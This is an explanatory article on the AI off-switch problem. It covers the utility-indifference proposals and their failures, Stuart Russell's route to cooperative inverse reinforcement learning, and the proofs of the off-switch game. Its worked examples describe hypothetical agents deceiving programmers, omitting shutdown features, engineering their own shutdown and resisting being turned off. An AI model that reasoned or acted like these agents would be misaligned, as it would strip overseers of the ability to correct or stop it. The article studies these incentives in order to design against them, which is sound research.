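The first part of f adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. Its total expected utility is therefore E[U_N | not pressed, a] whether or not anyone presses the button. In the example where shutdown is worth 3, behaving honestly gives f = 7 and a total of 10 in both cases, while deceiving the programmers gives f = 6 and a total of 9. The agent therefore behaves honestly. It still shuts down after a press because f is fixed by then, so only U_S can affect its second action.

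### Why the proposals fell short

The compensation also covers damage that the agent does to its own shutdown system. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machines stop when someone presses the button would reduce its normal work by 0.1 units. If a shutdown came, leaving this feature out would be a disaster, worth −100 according to U_S. But f would then rise to 110 and bring the total back to 10, while including the feature gives 9.9, so the agent leaves it out. Soares and colleagues proved that the agent would not give up any amount of normal work, however small, to make the machines obey the button.

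They thought Armstrong's own version avoided this failure, though it could still lead an agent to take bad gambles. Arbital later attributed much the same failure to the proposal in Armstrong's original report.

In a second failure, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility given an unpressed button is 10. The compensating term gives it the same amount if the arm presses the button, so the agent builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely. With larger stakes, an agent that could not reach its own button might plan to do something destructive after any disappointing result, so that people would shut it down.

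Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might fix the coin problem, but the machinery problem looked harder because it came from the compensation itself. They also could not say precisely how much normal work an agent should give up to keep its shutdown system intact. Even U_S is difficult to write down. A machine that stops halfway through lifting a steel beam could hurt somebody, and one that first dismantles everything it has built might have to keep running for days.

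They also rejected adding penalties for deception. An agent with a reason to deceive people would search for ways of misleading them that the definition in its code didn't cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element.

### The early objection to uncertainty

In the same paper, Soares and colleagues briefly discussed agents that are uncertain about their utility function. They accepted that such an agent might appear to change its preferences as it learned more, but argued that it would still resist correction if the programmers had wrongly specified how it should work out what is right.

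In their example, which they called overly simplistic, the programmers tell an agent to maximize people's internal satisfaction and leave it to discover what that involves. They expect that they can correct it by telling it they are dissatisfied. The agent investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and starts drugging them. When the programmers try to turn it off, it resists, because people without drugs would be less satisfied. The agent is uncertain which drug to use but certain that satisfaction is what matters, and the programmers' attempt to stop it gives it no information about whether satisfaction is the right goal.

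This example is weaker against a machine whose goal is to satisfy its owner's preferences, whatever they are. Such a machine can take her attempt to turn it off as evidence that she does not want people drugged. But its designers still have to specify how her behavior reveals her preferences, and if they get that wrong, the machine may misread the attempt and resist. Yudkowsky later developed a related objection called the problem of fully updated deference. The off-switch paper offered a positive reason for the machine to leave the switch alone, whereas utility indifference had only removed its reason to interfere.

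## How did Stuart Russell arrive at the idea, and why did the off switch become the test case?

Russell started from his own work on inverse reinforcement learning. In 2014 and 2015 he called for machines that learn human values, and he suggested that uncertainty about those values would make machines more careful. The off-switch argument appeared in June 2016, in his Scientific American article and in a talk by Hadfield-Menell. Documents from the time support this sequence, but the more personal parts of the story come from interviews the two men gave years later.

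### A question in a textbook

The textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig ends with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalls that the 1995 first edition raised good and bad possibilities but reached no firm conclusion. By the third edition, in 2010, many people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, but few were mainstream AI researchers. That edition mentioned Yudkowsky and Omohundro, so Russell knew something of the safety writers' arguments well before he proposed his own solution.

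By 2013, Russell writes, he thought superintelligent AI raised possibly the most important question facing humanity. That November he tried out his ideas on a mostly retired audience at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He listed five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future, including extinction and a visit from aliens, and argued that superintelligent AI would be the biggest. He then asked the audience to imagine that an advanced alien civilization had announced it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. People would panic, he said, yet they were doing very little about AI.

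### Paris and the German foreign ministry

Russell told Quanta Magazine in January 2020 that his approach began on the Paris metro in 2014, during a sabbatical from Berkeley. He was on his way to a choir rehearsal, learning Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei* through his headphones, when it struck him that the purpose of AI was to improve "the aggregate quality of human experience". He wondered how a machine could know what that was.

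A few months later, he and Bostrom were both at the German foreign ministry to discuss how to govern AI, and they talked about inverse reinforcement learning. Russell described the conversation as the point "where the two things came together". A machine that was uncertain what people prefer could use a version of inverse reinforcement learning to find out. Back in Berkeley, he and his collaborators began working on a cooperative form of the method, in which people help the machine learn.

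The date fits other accounts of where Russell was at the time. In *Human Compatible*, he says he was living in Paris in April 2014, and he held a research chair there from 2012 to 2014, according to the biography on O'Reilly's *Stuart Russell* page. In *Will AI rule the world?*, the Daily Telegraph journalist Harry de Quetteville places the metro ride "nearly 10 years ago", which is too vague to settle the year.

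The accounts differ more over how much of the idea came to him on the train. In the Quanta version, he found the goal on the metro and a way to pursue it in the conversation with Bostrom. Russell told de Quetteville that he also realized on the metro that AI does not know what the quality of human experience is, and that he then "tucked it away". The magazine article *AI and Uncertainty*, which draws on a 2022 interview with him, also includes the machine's uncertainty in that evening's insight. All three accounts date from at least five years after the event, so they are better evidence of how Russell came to see his idea than of what he thought that evening.

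### What he wrote at the time

In November 2014, Russell posted a comment on the website Edge in reply to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*. He said the main danger was a machine that is very good at making decisions and has the wrong objective, not one that becomes conscious and turns evil. He also repeated Omohundro's point that a capable machine would try to keep itself running to finish its task.

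Russell explained mathematically why a small omission from an objective can do a lot of harm. Suppose an outcome depends on n variables but the objective includes only k of them. A machine that optimizes the objective will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if a self-driving taxi's objective is to minimize travel time, the objective omits passenger comfort. The taxi will brake harder at every junction if that saves a tenth of a second, however sick its passengers feel.

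Russell concluded that AI researchers should change their goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". He compared this with nuclear fusion, where containing the reaction is part of the research. He did not mention inverse reinforcement learning in this comment, or suggest that a machine should be uncertain about its objective.

In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and was the first to sign it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), thousands of others signed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for grants funded by Elon Musk, the letter's 37th signatory.

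*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) set out the research that the letter supported. Russell wrote it with Daniel Dewey, who had earlier proposed the value learners described above, and the physicist Max Tegmark. It divided the work into four problems: verification, validity, security and control. Two of these contain the elements of the off-switch game.

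Validity is about whether engineers have built the right system. A robot vacuum cleaner designed to collect as much dirt as possible can do very well by dumping out its dirt and collecting it again. Russell and colleagues suggested inverse reinforcement learning as one way for a machine to learn what people want when they cannot write it down.

Control is about whether people can fix a system they built wrongly. Here the article discusses machines that avoid being shut down, cites the corrigibility paper, and suggests looking for utility functions or decision procedures that remove this tendency. It treats the two problems separately and never suggests that a machine might accept being shut down because it was still learning what people want.

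### Caution before deference

Russell came closer to this in his 2015 Edge essay, which described inverse reinforcement learning as a form of preference elicitation. He wrote that a domestic robot watching its owner make coffee should learn to play its part in a decision problem it shares with her, rather than learn to want coffee itself.

Russell gave five reasons to be optimistic about teaching human values to machines. There is plenty of information about what people do and how they judge one another, machines can share what they learn, and companies have a financial reason to get this right. He also thought the task was no harder in principle than learning how the rest of the world works. Finally, he thought designers could make a machine averse to risk and give it "very broad priors", so it would start by treating many different sets of human values as possible. Before doing anything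 serious, such a machine would talk with people at length and study their history and literature to find out what they want.

This gives a machine a reason to consult people, but it relies on two assumptions where the 2016 proof would need only one. Take the robot from earlier, whose task is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner. If it can't ask her, acting has an expected value of 2, so it acts. Now suppose it is risk-averse and counts every loss double. Acting is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1, so it does nothing.

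If the owner can answer truthfully, both robots expect 5, so both should ask. Asking gains the ordinary robot 3 and the risk-averse one 5, so the risk-averse one would wait longer for an answer. Risk aversion makes a machine more cautious, especially when it can't consult anybody, but a machine that isn't risk-averse can still have a reason to consult people. Russell's essay does not discuss what the machine would do if someone tried to switch it off.

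In his April 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, Russell still seemed to be thinking mainly about how machines could learn values. He called this "the question I'm working on right now" and gave inverse reinforcement learning as one answer. He admitted that the phrase "provably aligned" was deliberately provocative, since human values may always be somewhat mysterious. But he hoped to prove that a machine that got the basics right could not do much harm.

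In the interview, Russell discusses proving that a machine could never overwrite the goals people had given it, but the off switch does not come up. He thought such a proof would be fairly easy for the program that had recently learned to play Atari games, because it could act only inside the game, but harder for a machine that could reach the equipment that records its score. The proof would be little comfort if people had given the machine the wrong goals. Russell did not yet know whether machines would need ever more accurate value functions as they became more intelligent.

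### Why a switch?

In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, Hadfield-Menell said the idea for the off-switch paper "really came from two places".

The Berkeley group wanted to express the ideas in MIRI's corrigibility paper, by Soares and colleagues, as an assistance game. Hadfield-Menell thought the two models differed mainly in what the machine can learn. In the MIRI model, he said, the agent cannot get any more information about its utility function, so its designers have to make it indifferent to being shut down. He said that model had no human in it, which is a little too strong, because programmers do press the button. But their decision gives the agent no information about whether its work is any good. In the Berkeley model, the person's choice depends on what she wants, so the machine can learn from it.

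The other source was the reaction to Russell's talks to AI researchers about existential risk. People kept asking why a dangerous machine couldn't just be turned off. Russell and his students thought it fairly obvious that a machine with a task would have a reason to prevent this, but they found that many researchers did not see it. Part of the paper's purpose was to make the point so clearly that it would be hard to miss. Hadfield-Menell said that the point was easy to put into English and "frankly not that hard to show with math".

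The off switch was a good test case partly because it is simple. Almost any machine can have one, and the person has only two choices. Hadfield-Menell valued models he could explain to friends with no technical background. Russell had a more ambitious reason. In a passage from *Human Compatible* quoted by Quanta, he called the off switch "the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems", because if people can turn a machine off, they may be able to control it in other ways too.

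The group's interest in the machine's reasons also explains why the game lets the robot decide whether the human can switch it off. When Filan questioned this choice, Hadfield-Menell replied that they wanted to know whether a machine would have an incentive to avoid oversight, so the model had to let it do so.

Hadfield-Menell said the paper had "not really" convinced the people it was aimed at. He thought they had moved on to other subjects, and that some of them had mainly worried that talk of danger would bring back the funding cuts that followed the AI boom of the 1980s. This is one side's account of why the other side disagreed. He also thought the paper and others like it had helped make existential risk less taboo among AI researchers.

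### The talks of summer 2016

Records from 2016 support much of what Hadfield-Menell remembered. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)* describes a series of talks and workshops that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute held at MIRI's Berkeley offices from May 27 to June 17 that year. More than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, though average daily attendance was only 15, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016).

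Russell gave the opening keynote. According to the abstract published by the Future of Humanity Institute, he would argue that AI needed "a fundamental reorientation" toward provably beneficial systems and would answer people who disagreed. The plan to answer them fits Hadfield-Menell's memory that Russell kept running into objections. By then, "provably aligned" had become "provably beneficial". About 36 minutes into the talk, Russell turned to his recent work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Alan Fern, who had studied assistants that infer a person's hidden goal, also spoke.

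Hadfield-Menell spoke on Wednesday, June 8, during a week on how to specify preferences in MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI*. The schedule lists his talk under a title beginning "The Off-Switch: Designing Corrigible, yet Functional". In his abstract, which the Future of Humanity Institute also published, he says that a corrigible agent should at least let its programmers turn it off, and that a functional one can carry out non-trivial tasks. The difficulty is meeting both conditions at once, since a robot that does nothing will not resist its off switch, and a robot that fetches coffee even when people try to stop it is still functional.

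The abstract uses MIRI's term and minimum requirement, so the 2021 interview is not the only evidence of the corrigibility paper's influence. MIRI presented the talk as a follow-up to the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and reported that both drew a lot of interest at the event.

### A center at Berkeley

By then Russell had several grants for this and other research, including about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute (the nonprofit behind the 2015 open letter), about $280,000 from DARPA (the US military research agency), and about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust (a British foundation). Most of this money was already committed or soon would be, and he did not plan to announce a new center without much more funding.

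The money came from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that had made AI risk a major priority for 2016. It recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year, to launch CHAI. The center's notice of the award is dated August 29 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016). Russell thought the center could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, and he had applied to the National Science Foundation for more funding.

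Open Philanthropy explained the grant mainly as a way to build a new field. It expected a center at a major university to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it. It also hoped the center would help establish the subject as a normal part of AI and machine learning. Russell himself was another reason for the grant. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI, and it thought he communicated well and had a good reputation among his colleagues.

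The funder was fairly cautious about the result. It gave a 50 percent chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think the center had a reasonably good reputation.

Abbeel and Dragan, who worked with Russell and Hadfield-Menell on the off-switch paper, were among the center's first senior researchers. Others included the psychologist Tom Griffiths and computer scientists at Cornell and Michigan. The funder's list of possible research topics began with inverse reinforcement learning from sources such as text and video, and also included the structure of human values and how to define an objective in terms of vague concepts such as health. Neither off switches nor corrigibility was on the list, although Hadfield-Menell had given his talk less than three months earlier.

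## How does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning work?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a game between a human, H, and a robot, R, who share one payoff. The payoff depends on what H wants, which only H knows, so R has to learn it from what H does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of the problem of aligning a machine's values with people's. The paper doesn't discuss off switches, but the off-switch game is a very small CIRL game.

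### Making coffee for someone else

A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and then adopts the inferred reward as its own goal will imitate the person it watched. Russell had warned against this mistake in his 2015 Edge essay. Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021) that after watching someone's morning routine, such a robot would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A useful robot would make the coffee while the person washed. An easy fix is to give the robot the permanent objective of maximizing the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

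The assumption that people behave as if nobody were watching is harder to fix. Someone who makes her coffee as efficiently as possible teaches a robot little about what to do when the coffee runs out. She could instead explain each step and show the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, and the robot could ask what the button with the steam symbol does. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of a surgeon with a student. She points out mistakes to avoid and describes what she would do if something went wrong, which she would have no reason to do if she were operating alone.

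An algorithm that assumes she is alone will misread this behavior. It can't make proper use of language either. If she describes her goals in words, Hadfield-Menell said, the algorithm learns only how she would like it to talk.

### The definition

A CIRL game consists of

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩,

where

- S is the set of possible states of the world;
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions available to H and to R;
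- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the current state and both actions;
- Θ is the set of possible values of θ, a parameter that represents what H wants;
- r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ;
- P₀(s₀, θ) is the prior probability of each combination of starting state and θ;
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

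The game begins with a random draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. H observes θ and R does not, but both know P₀. At each step they both observe the current state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, and both want to maximize the expected total

E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)].

R chooses its actions using only the history of states and actions, so it can't work out θ from the rewards it has received.

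*The Off Switch*, the slides for Hadfield-Menell's June 2016 talk, shows this definition beside that of an ordinary Markov decision process. CIRL adds a second set of actions and replaces the known reward function with one that depends on a hidden parameter.

H teaches and R learns when doing so increases the reward they share, though the definition of CIRL doesn't require either. Economists study a related problem in which an employer has to give the right incentives to an employee who has separate goals. In CIRL, R has no competing goals, and things go wrong only because it lacks information about θ.

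Russell later called these games assistance games. Hadfield-Menell uses that term more broadly, and describes CIRL as the simplest case.

### Paperclips and staples

The 2016 paper includes a small example about making office supplies, which Russell retells in *Human Compatible* with a human called Harriet and a robot called Robbie. A paperclip is worth θ dollars to Harriet and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Robbie initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

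Harriet goes first and makes two paperclips, one paperclip and one staple, or two staples. Robbie sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples. Making 50 of each is always worth $50, since a paperclip and a staple together are worth $1.

Suppose Harriet takes no account of Robbie. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5, two staples if it is below, and one of each if it is exactly 0.5. If Robbie knows this and sees two paperclips, he concludes that θ is between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. He expects 90 paperclips to be worth 90 × 0.75 = $67.50, which is better than $50, so he makes them. By the same reasoning, he makes 90 staples if he sees two staples. If he sees one of each, he makes 50 of each.

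Now suppose Harriet knows how Robbie will respond. She is really choosing between these totals:

| Harriet makes | Robbie then makes | Total value to Harriet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |

Making two paperclips is better than making one of each only if 92θ is more than 51. The threshold is where

92θ = 51, so θ = 51/92 ≈ 0.554.

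By symmetry, two staples are better only if θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446. Between these values she should make one of each.

Robbie has no reason to change his responses. From two paperclips, he now infers that θ is between 0.554 and 1, with an average of about 0.777, so he still makes 90 paperclips. From one of each, he infers that θ is close to 0.5, so he still makes 50 of each, which are worth $50, compared with about $45 for 90 of either item. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a **Nash equilibrium**.

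If θ is 0.52, two paperclips are worth $1.04 to Harriet and one of each is worth $1.00. If she ignores that Robbie is watching, she makes two paperclips and he makes 90 more, for a total of 92 × 0.52 = $47.84. If she makes one of each, the total is $51. Making one of each loses her 4 cents on her own turn but gains her $3.20 on Robbie's, so ignoring him would cost her $3.16.

Averaged over all values of θ, though, teaching raises the total only from $69.00 to about $69.27, because Harriet changes her behavior only when she is nearly indifferent between the two items. Robbie never learns the exact value of θ, but for almost every value he makes the same items he would have made if he had known it.

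### Experts and teachers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this example to prove a theorem about apprenticeship learning, in which a person demonstrates a task and the robot later does it alone. If the person acts as an expert who ignores the robot, the robot's best response is to infer her reward function with inverse reinforcement learning. Once it works alone, the averaging argument applies, so it should act on the average θ. But in some games, including this one, the person's best response to such a robot is to stop acting like an expert. Her choice does not always change, though. If a paperclip is worth 90 cents to Harriet, she makes two paperclips whether or not she is trying to teach.

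They also tested how much teaching might help in a larger problem. In a simulation, H steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game, and the robot moved by itself for the second half. The reward on each square depended on its distance from either 3 or 10 fixed points. The robot knew where the points were but not the weight of each one, which could be anything from −1 to 1. It estimated these weights from H's path using a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning.

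One simulated H was an expert who simply collected as much reward as possible. The other was a teacher that chose the path τ with the highest value of

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) measures how much time the path spends near each point, and φ(τ)·θ is the reward it collects. The term φ_θ is the pattern of visits the robot would be expected to produce if it knew θ. The teacher therefore accepted less reward to show the robot a pattern worth copying, and η set how much weight the teacher gave to this. In an example with two rewarding areas, the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, while the teacher visited both.

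The researchers drew 500 random sets of weights for each number of points and ran both versions of H on every set. They measured the robot's **regret**, which is how much reward it lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true weights. With 3 points, average regret was 11.3 after an expert demonstration and 0.2 after a teaching one. With 10 points, the averages were 16.1 and 4.3, respectively.

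With 10 points, teaching reduced regret by almost three quarters, even though the error in the estimated weights fell only from 15.3 to 13.3. The robot could do well without accurately estimating everything H valued, as long as the errors had little effect on its choices.

These gains are much larger than in the paperclip game, but no people took part. The simulated teacher knew which kind of algorithm the robot was using and planned its path accordingly. The experiment shows what a well-informed teacher could achieve but doesn't test how close real people would come.

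### Finding the best pair of policies

The paperclip game is small enough to solve by hand, but planning for two players who hold different information is generally extremely hard, because each may have to reason about what the other knows, what the other thinks they know, and so on. The time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

CIRL is easier to solve because θ is the only thing the players don't both observe. H sees everything R sees, so if she knows how R interprets her actions, she can work out what R believes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this fact to turn the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process with a single decision maker.

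"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players can see. At each step, the coordinator tells R what to do and gives H a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. H then takes the action listed for the true θ. For Harriet, the rule might be to make two paperclips if θ is above 0.554, two staples if it is below 0.446, and one of each otherwise. Any pair of policies H and R could follow can be written as a series of such instructions, and the players can carry out any plan the coordinator makes, so the coordinator's best plan is also the best pair of policies.

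The hidden state in this new problem is the state of the world together with θ, so there are |S| × |Θ| possibilities. In any partially observable Markov decision process, an optimal policy needs to depend only on the current belief about the hidden state. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which R uses only the current state of the world and its belief about θ, and H uses only that state, R's belief, and θ itself.

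The calculation can still be enormous, because the coordinator has to consider every rule it could give H. If H has 3 possible actions and θ has 10 possible values, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later presented a way to avoid this exponential growth.

### Agreeing on a code

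The best pair of policies is the one the players would choose if they could agree on a plan before H learned θ. Real people haven't made such an agreement with the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this but left open how two independent players would arrive at matching policies.

Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that the paperclip game has only one equilibrium, but the opposite code is also an equilibrium. If Robbie answers two staples with 90 paperclips, and two paperclips with 90 staples, Harriet should make two staples whenever θ is above 49/88, or about 0.557. Robbie is then right to take two staples as a request for paperclips, and neither player gains by changing strategy alone. This equilibrium is worth about $68.28 on average, about a dollar less than the ordinary code.

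Harriet can get much less value if she and Robbie use different codes. If θ is 0.9 and she makes two paperclips, she expects Robbie to make 90 more, for a total of $82.80. But if Robbie uses the opposite code and makes 90 staples, she gets $10.80. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that some games have several optimal pairs of policies in which the robot interprets the same behavior in opposite ways.

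The thesis also gives a more natural example, in which H and R cook together. H wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. In each round, H and R can each prepare one unit of an ingredient. A cooperative H who wants soup starts with tomatoes, because R can safely start with bread or meat. So if H starts with bread, R can conclude that she wants a sandwich, although both recipes need bread. This lets them finish either recipe in two rounds.

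Now suppose H ignores R and starts with a random ingredient from her recipe. She starts with bread half the time if she wants a sandwich and a third of the time if she wants soup. Seeing bread should therefore raise R's probability of a sandwich only from 50 to 60 percent. If R wrongly assumes that she is cooperating, it becomes certain that she wants a sandwich.

A robot may not know whether a person is trying to teach it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that takes the person's behavior literally is more robust to being wrong about this than one that assumes she is teaching. Their experiments with human data supported the result. It is consistent with the 2016 theorem, which is about how H should behave when she knows how R will respond, but it means designers can't safely assume people will behave that way.

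### What the framework assumes

CIRL has only one human, and she knows her own preferences. Russell suggests that Harriet can stand in for all of humanity, but this ignores disagreements between people. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the real version of the game has many people and rewards that change over time.

In the 2016 definition, θ never changes after the start of the game. If Harriet comes to prefer staples after Robbie has learned that she likes paperclips, he treats her old and new choices as evidence about a single preference. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a version in which the hidden information can change from one round to the next.

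*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that if some values can't be compared on a common scale, the utility function the machine is trying to estimate does not exist. A prior over θ can't represent this possibility, because it assumes that Harriet has a utility function and only expresses doubt about which one.

The framework also assumes that the prior is correct, since the game draws θ from the same distribution that R starts with. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still uses a prior known to both players. In practice, engineers would have to supply one, and they could get it wrong. Suppose Robbie starts out certain that a paperclip is worth at most 40 cents to Harriet, when it is really worth 90. If she makes two paperclips, he can only treat this as a mistake. He still thinks a staple is worth at least 60 cents, so he makes 90 staples. These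 are worth $9 to her, while 90 paperclips would have been worth $81. Further evidence wouldn't correct him, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ended their paper with the hope of designing machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Their theorems describe the best pair of policies when the prior is right, but they do not prove that a machine with the wrong prior would converge.

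## What does the off-switch game prove?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot trying to do what is best for a person never does better by disabling its off switch, provided she always makes the right decision about using it. If the robot also thinks its plan could be good or bad for her, leaving the decision to her is strictly better than any alternative. They then worked out when the robot should still defer to someone who makes mistakes.

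### The rules

R has a plan that would be worth U to H, where U may be positive or negative. H knows U, but R has only a probability distribution over it. R moves first and has three options:

- **Act:** R carries out the plan without giving H a chance to stop it. The payoff is U.
- **Switch itself off:** The payoff is 0.
- **Wait:** R tells H what it would like to do and lets her decide. The payoff is U if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she presses the switch.

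Acting without H's permission includes disabling the switch and any other way of getting around her. Both players receive the same payoff, the value of the outcome to H. Setting the value of shutdown at 0 is only a choice of scale, so U measures how much better or worse the plan is for her than shutdown.

R may be uncertain about U because it does not know H's tastes or because H knows a fact that R doesn't, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in a footnote that a robot that knows H's utility function perfectly could still choose something she knows to be disastrous. For example, it might know exactly which hotels she likes but not that her meeting has been cancelled.

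### The proof for a rational human

Let π(U) be the probability that H lets the plan go ahead when it is worth U to her. Waiting has an expected value of E[π(U)U], since a press of the switch contributes nothing. If R doesn't wait, it will choose the better of acting, which has an expected value of E[U], and switching itself off. The incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}.

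Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the same result as subtracting each one separately and keeping the smaller answer, so

Δ = min{E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[π(U)U]}.

The first term in the brackets is what R gains by waiting instead of acting, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of switching itself off.

A rational H lets the plan go ahead if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. This makes π(U) equal to 1 or 0, and the formula becomes

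Δ = min{E[max(−U, 0)], E[max(U, 0)]}.

Neither max(−U, 0) nor max(U, 0) can be negative, so their averages can't be either, and Δ ≥ 0. If R gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, both averages are above zero, so Δ > 0 and waiting is better than every other choice.

If H is rational, waiting for H's decision is worth exactly as much to R as knowing U would be. H lets R act when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, which is what R would do itself if it knew U.

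If R is instead certain of U and H is rational, Δ is 0, so R has no reason either to disable the switch or to leave it working. Any chance that H will make a mistake then gives R a reason not to wait for H. Suppose R is certain that its plan is worth 4, and H would wrongly stop it 10 percent of the time. Waiting is worth 3.6 and acting is worth 4, so R acts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is certain of U will wait only if H is rational. This result is their formal version of the problem with the standard model.

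### Booking a hotel

In *Human Compatible*, Russell illustrates the theorem with Robbie's decision about whether to book Harriet an expensive hotel room. Robbie thinks the room's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −40 to +60.

Booking the room without asking has an expected value of +10, the midpoint of the range. If Robbie asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that the room is worth more than 0 to Harriet, in which case she will accept it. The average value of the rooms she would accept is 30. There is a 40 percent chance that she will refuse, which gives 0. Asking is therefore worth

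0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18,

and Δ = 18 − 10 = 8. The gain comes entirely from the bookings Harriet would prevent, which make up 40 percent of the cases and would cost her 20 on average.

Robbie should ask Harriet even if he is pessimistic about the booking. If the range were −60 to +40, booking would have an expected value of −10, so without Harriet's help he would do nothing. Asking would be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, because she might want the room.

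*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) changes the range to −10 to +90, so that Robbie is 90 percent sure the room is a good idea. Booking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Robbie should still ask, but Δ has fallen from 8 to 0.5. The game assumes that interrupting Harriet has no downside. If the interruption reduced the value of asking by 1, Robbie should ask her about Russell's hotel but not about Neth's.

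### How the incentive changes with uncertainty

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also calculated Δ for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell-shaped curve. If the mean μ is positive, the standard deviation is σ and H is rational, then

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ).

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. The formula gives these results:

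| Mean of R's belief | Standard deviation | Chance that H stops the plan | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 31% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4 | 40% | 1.15 |
| 3 | 2 | 7% | 0.06 |

The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, grows with its uncertainty and shrinks as it expects its plan to do more good. The theorem guarantees only that Δ is not negative. At a standard deviation of 0.5, Δ is so close to zero that a very small loss from waiting would cancel it.

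### Why the human has to be a player

The result depends on H choosing for reasons connected with U. Suppose instead that the switch is as random as lightning, and the plan goes ahead with probability p whatever it is worth. Waiting then has an expected value of

p × E[U] + (1 − p) × 0.

If cancellations were random, the value of waiting would lie between E[U] and 0, so it couldn't be higher than both. For example, if a random event cancelled 40 percent of Robbie's bookings, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6. Harriet also cancels 40 percent of the bookings, but waiting for her decision is worth 18 because she cancels the bad ones.

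If the switch is random, waiting can at best equal one of the other options. It does so if E[U] is 0 or the outcome of waiting is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard this as essentially the indifference result in the corrigibility paper by Soares and colleagues.

### When the human makes mistakes

To allow for mistakes, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a noisily rational H, who lets the plan go ahead with probability

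π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

The number β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 1, she wrongly stops a plan worth 1 to her 27 percent of the time, but for a plan worth 5, her error rate is below 1 percent. As β approaches 0, she becomes perfectly rational. If β is extremely large, she chooses almost at random.

They proved that if R's belief is a normal distribution, then

Δ = σ²E[π̇] − |μ|Pr(C).

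The symbols have the following meanings:

- μ and σ² are the mean and variance of R's belief about U.
- π̇ is the slope of π, or how quickly H becomes more likely to allow the plan as its value rises. E[π̇] is the average slope, weighted by R's belief.
- C is a correction, which means that H overrules R's best guess. If μ is positive, R would have acted, so a correction is a press of the switch. If μ is negative, R would have switched itself off, so a correction is H letting the plan go ahead. Pr(C) is the probability of a correction.

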